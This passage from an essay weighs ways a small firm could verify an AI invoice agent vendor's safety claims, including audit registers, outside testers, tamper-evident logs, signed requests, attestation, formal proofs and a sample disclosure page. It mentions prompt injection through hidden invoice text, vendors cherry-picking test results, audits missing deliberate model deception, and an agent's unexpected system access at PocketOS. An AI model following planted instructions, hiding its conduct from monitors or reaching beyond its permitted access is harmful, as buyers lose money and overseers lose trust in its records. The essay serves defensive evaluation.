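Much of the evidence a buyer can already get has some of these properties. Dropbox's 2011 sentence about passwords was specific enough for outsiders to refute, but it came with no promise to customers if it proved false. A good SOC 2 report identifies the system, the period and the auditor, but it stays in circulation after the vendor replaces the model. Vendors will probably resist the voiding event and the consequence most, since both can cost them money. For the same reason, those two properties best distinguish careful vendors from careless ones.

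### Public registers and outside testers

A public register of audits would be one of the cheapest improvements. It would list each product, the auditor, the scope, the period and the outcome, as the STAR registry partly does for AI systems. With a full register of SOC 2 reports, the office manager could confirm in a minute that a report exists. Researchers could compare breach rates at audited and unaudited vendors, and an accounting firm that signed hundreds of reports in a few months would stand out. The register should also include failed and abandoned audits, because otherwise a vendor could try several auditors and list only the favourable result. Even then, an entry would not prove that the auditor who signed the report did the work.

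Outside testers can measure what the agent does, but their results are much less useful if the vendor decides which ones to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the most advanced AI companies, notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information.

Suppose hidden instructions succeed against an agent 3% of the time, and the vendor hires five firms to make 100 attempts each. Any one firm has about a 19% chance of seeing no more than one success. If the vendor can publish only the best of the five results, there is a 66% chance that it can advertise an attack success rate of 1% or less. The vendor can't hide the other results if the firms have a contractual right to publish them.

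### Signed logs and signed requests

A log that nobody can quietly rewrite would help the firm investigate an entry like the 2.14 a.m. change to a supplier's bank details. For each new entry, the software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the entry and the previous fingerprint:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing one character in an old log entry changes its fingerprint and every later one. The vendor could still alter an entry and recompute the fingerprints, so someone else has to hold a copy of the latest one. If the vendor emails it to the firm every evening, the firm can later check whether the log it downloads matches the one that existed on a given night.

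This is easy for one agent, but Brundage and colleagues want tamper-evident logs across a developer's entire infrastructure, which is far harder. At either scale, an event that the software never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. The firm can catch some omissions by comparing the log with the accounting program's own history.

Cryptographic signatures can also show which service sent a web request. The service signs each request with a private key that only it holds, and the website checks the signature against the service's public key. The standard for this is RFC 9421, published in February 2024. Willison found these signatures on requests from ChatGPT Agent in August 2025, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* describes the same method for its current browsing agent. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft from the body that sets internet standards,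 proposes that providers sign every request their bots make.

In Willison's example, the signature covered the website's name, the type of request, the page's address and the sender's identity, and it expired after an hour. It did not cover the body of the request, where a form's contents normally go, so it could show that ChatGPT contacted a page but not what ChatGPT typed there.

An accounting program could refuse any command that the agent vendor had not digitally signed. A thief with stolen tokens, like those taken from Drift, would then also need the vendor's signing key. But if the invoice agent follows instructions hidden in white text in an invoice, its request will still have a valid signature.

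### Proving which software or model is running

With hardware attestation, a chip in the server computes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs it with a key built into the chip. An outsider compares this fingerprint with the one from a version somebody has already examined. A match shows that the examined version is running on that machine, but the buyer still depends on whoever examined it. The chip's signature also doesn't cover a rented model that runs on another company's servers.

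Brundage and colleagues include hardware attestation only in their most demanding kind of audit, which they thought might be ready in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related technique that uses secure hardware to let an outsider evaluate a model without either side revealing its secrets. They tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

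Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) addresses the rented model more directly. A user can't currently tell whether a reply came from the advertised model or from a cheaper one that a routing service substituted. The paper describes a method in which the provider commits to a particular model and supplies a cryptographic proof with each reply that this model produced it. The method is still at the research stage, but if it becomes practical, the 12-person firm, or more likely its IT provider, could verify the vendor's answer about which model the agent uses. The proof would not show whether the model had been deceived by a fraudulent invoice, because it covers only which model produced the reply.

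### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a stated range, not just the ones a test tries. Such proofs about software used to take experts years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem.

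EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out the exact limits of the guarantees. They cover 239 small test programs built from the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. The guarantees don't cover whether the results are correct, so a library could meet that standard and still calculate an invoice total wrongly.

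Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof covers only the specification and the model of the program that its author wrote down. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells formal verification, so it has an interest in stressing the need for experts, but the point is correct. They discuss a case similar to the invoice agent, in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a toolkit for building agents into formal logic, which led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real, but say that finding them didn't show that the remaining code was correct.

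The invoice agent's vendor could specify that its software never sends a payment instruction unless a user has approved the same amount and account number. Someone could prove this for the ordinary program that checks the model's requests, and the guarantee would then hold no matter what text an attacker hid in an invoice. It is much harder to specify that the agent "is never fooled by a fraudulent invoice", because that would require an exact definition of fraud.

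| Method | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Rough cost to a small vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public register | An audit exists, with this scope and date | Whether the auditor did the work | Very low |
| Testers free to publish | How the agent behaved in their tests | New attacks and later versions | High |
| Tamper-evident log | Nobody has altered the record since | Events that the software never recorded | Low |
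| Signed web requests | Which service sent the request | Whether it should have sent it | Low |
| Hardware attestation | Which software a machine is running | Whether that software is safe | Moderate to high |
| Provable inference | Which model produced a reply | Whether the reply is right | Unclear |
| Machine-checked proof | A program has a stated property | Anything missing from the specification | High, but falling |

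Only the testers measure how an agent behaves. The other methods establish facts about paperwork, records, software or access. A vendor that advertises "cryptographically verified AI" may be relying on readers to miss this difference. A proven limit on access is still very useful to a buyer.

### Audits with a stated level of confidence

An auditor can combine several of these methods, so buyers need to know how deeply the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of depth for audits of companies that develop advanced AI.

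| Level | Typical length | What it can catch | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps and dangers that standard tests reveal | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Sloppy practice and selective reporting of results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
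| 3. High | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden systems | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and in January 2026 they thought only the lowest level could be achieved straight away. Several of them work for organisations that assess or insure AI, including AIUC, and would gain from more auditing. Yet they are unusually candid in listing what each kind of audit would miss, which a buyer can't learn from a badge on a trust page.

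An invoice agent doesn't need an audit on this scale. Even the cheapest would cost as much as 250 customers pay in a year at $1,200 each. A small vendor could still use the same format, with the tester stating how long the work took, what access they had and what the test could not have detected. It could also adopt the rule that findings expire automatically when the conditions they depend on change.

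### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a voluntary accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them and set up board committees to review the findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026).

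The companies set dates in December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each will hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for its controls in place by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such unexpected access is a fair description of what the agent did at PocketOS.

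However, Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the auditors have no deadline. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports that companies face no stated consequences for ignoring it. The accord falls short as a disclosure in several ways, though it may lead to better disclosures.

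The accord also doesn't apply to vendors that build on these companies' models. The invoice agent's vendor might learn something useful from an audit of its model's developer, but the audit, like a system card, would not cover the finished agent. If a vendor advertises "built on a White House-audited model" next year, that claim will be about the model's developer.

### Product security labels

A small business is more likely to read a label than an audit report. Since 2020, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has run a four-level labelling scheme for connected devices such as routers and cameras. Manufacturers declare that their products meet the two lower levels, which cover basics such as unique default passwords and software updates, while approved laboratories test products for the two higher levels. A similar label for AI agents would at least show buyers whether a claim rests on the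 vendor's own statement or a laboratory's test.

The United States has had more trouble with its label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) created the framework for this voluntary label for consumer wireless devices in March 2024. It conditionally approved 11 organisations to administer the label and chose the testing company UL Solutions to lead them (FCC, 2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026), the agency paused the programme in June 2025 over the company's joint venture and testing sites in China. UL Solutions stepped down that December. When the FCC named the ioXt Alliance as the new leader in April 2026, it was still finalising how the scheme would work (FCC, 2026).

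The label stalled over who would run it, though its design had no obvious flaws. A label for AI agents would raise the same question, because the organisations that know most about testing agents often work for the companies that sell them.

Buyers seem to understand simple label statements. In *Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers' Risk Perception and Willingness to Purchase IoT Devices?*, Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,371 people about labels for smart devices. Participants generally saw more risk in statements describing riskier practices, such as selling data. But their willingness to buy did not always follow the risk they saw, sometimes because the safer option seemed less convenient. These results come from a survey about household devices, and "we sell your data" is much easier to interpret than "12 of 400 attacks worked". A disclosure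 for agents should therefore explain what the successful attacks did.

### A sample disclosure for the invoice agent

The vendor of the $100 agent could publish a one-page disclosure like the one below. All the details are invented, and a real disclosure would name the model, the companies and the insurer.

**Invoice Agent 3.2: safety disclosure, 1 December 2026. Expires 1 June 2027.**

| | Statement | Who could verify it |
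|---|---|---|
| 1. Version | This page covers version 3.2 and the model named here. The version number appears on every approval screen. | The buyer can check the version number. Only the vendor and the model developer can confirm the model. |
| 2. Access | The agent has its own login. It can read one mail folder and draft bills. It cannot edit suppliers, release payments or delete records. | The buyer, by trying each action with that login; the accounting program's support staff, for commands sent by programs |
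| 3. Approval | Your bank releases a payment only after a named user approves it there. No setting in our product changes this. | The buyer and the bank |
| 4. Attacks | In September 2026, an outside firm made ten attempts on version 3.2 in each of 40 tasks, adapting its attacks. Twelve worked, in five tasks. Nine altered a memo and three produced a false draft bill. | The testing firm, which may publish its full results without our consent |
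| 5. Mistakes | In October 2026, we checked 1,000 real invoices from 25 customers. Fourteen drafts had the wrong supplier, amount or date. | Those customers; other buyers can only compare the rate with their own |
| 6. Records | The log shows every email the agent opens and every record it changes. We keep it for 90 days and email you its fingerprint each evening. | The buyer can detect later alterations, and some omissions by comparing the log with the accounting program |
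| 7. Data | Invoice text goes to the model developer and one hosting company. Neither may train models on it. | An auditor, from the contracts and settings. The buyer cannot observe this. |
| 8. Incidents | Two customers have reported that hidden text altered a draft. Neither lost money. We add new cases within 72 hours of learning of them. | The customers affected. Nobody outside can rule out others. |
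| 9. Changes | Lines 4 and 5 are void if we change the model, its instructions, the connected programs or the agent's permissions, until we repeat both tests. | The buyer can see a new version number, but not a change the vendor fails to number |
| 10. If we are wrong | This page is part of your contract. If line 2 or 3 is false, we repay the resulting loss up to $25,000. If any other line is false, you may leave with a refund of the past 12 months' fees. | The insurer can confirm that it backs the promise, and a court can enforce it |

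The office manager could verify lines 2 and 3 almost completely during the trial, and those lines do the most to prevent a large loss. The last column shows that the firm has to trust somebody else for line 7. Most sales pages use the same confident tone for facts a buyer can check and facts it has to take on trust.

The error rate in line 5 is 1.4%. If the invoices were a fair sample, the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 2.3%, so a firm with 200 invoices a month should expect roughly two to five wrong drafts. But the vendor chose the 25 customers and may have chosen those with the tidiest invoices, so line 5 is weaker evidence than line 4, although its sample is larger.

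### Objections

A vendor could fill in every line truthfully and still mislead buyers. It could hire a tester known for easy attacks, train the agent to resist that tester's methods, or move a risky feature into a second product that the page doesn't cover. Brundage and colleagues warn about the last problem, which they call "portfolio blindness", where people mistake an audit of a company's best-behaved system for an audit of the whole company.

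Some rules would make test results harder to game. The tester should choose the attacks and keep them from the vendor beforehand. The vendor should also announce each test before it begins, so that buyers can notice if a result is missing. Statements about the agent's access are harder to game, because the simplest way for the vendor to pass the buyer's check is to remove the permission, which is what the buyer wants.

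The cost of outside testing could be a problem for small vendors. A vendor with 500 customers at $100 a month earns $600,000 a year. If an outside attack test costs $15,000 and the vendor repeats it every quarter, testing takes a tenth of its revenue, or $10 per customer a month. A vendor with 5,000 customers would spend $1 per customer a month. Requiring every vendor to publish such tests would therefore favour large companies, and might drive out a careful small one.

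But most of the page costs little to produce. Lines 2, 3 and 6 mainly require the vendor to limit a login and keep a proper log, which it should be doing anyway. A small vendor could publish those lines first and write "not yet tested by outsiders" in line 4. Buyers could also share the cost of a test. A trade association with 200 members could commission one $15,000 test for $75 per member, and the tester would then be working for the buyers.

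Any test result can go out of date when the model changes, and Brundage and colleagues note that smaller changes, such as a relaxed filter or a newly connected program, can also alter the risk. If the vendor changes its agent every six weeks and retesting takes two weeks, lines 4 and 5 will be void a third of the time. The vendor could retest before releasing each new version, but customers would then wait two more weeks for it. If the new version fixes a security flaw, it is better to release it first and mark the lines void until retesting is done. Lines 2 and 3 still hold after the model changes, because the accounting program and the bank enforce them.

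The model developer may also change the model without telling the vendor. To catch this, the vendor could run the same 50 test invoices through the agent every night and investigate any change in the results. This would probably reveal large changes in the agent's ordinary work but could easily miss a small change in its resistance to attack.

Attackers can also read disclosures. Publishing the exact wording of the 12 successful attacks would be reckless, since anyone could send them to the vendor's other customers. The vendor can publish the number of successful attacks, the type of task and the damage, and give the wording only to people who need it to fix the problem. Naming the model helps attackers only a little, since attacks written for one model often work on others. Disclosing that the agent can't edit supplier records would mostly discourage attackers from trying to make it do so.

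Finally, most buyers may never read the page. Many of the large companies that bought from DeepDelver's employer never looked at its audit report, and an office manager has less time than they do. But not everyone has to read it, because all the customers of a $100 agent get much the same product. If each of 500 customers has a 1 in 200 chance of checking line 2 properly, there is a 92% chance that at least one will. The others benefit only if that customer can tell them about a false claim. Some software contracts forbid customers to publish test results, so the vendor should add a sentence to line 10 allowing it.
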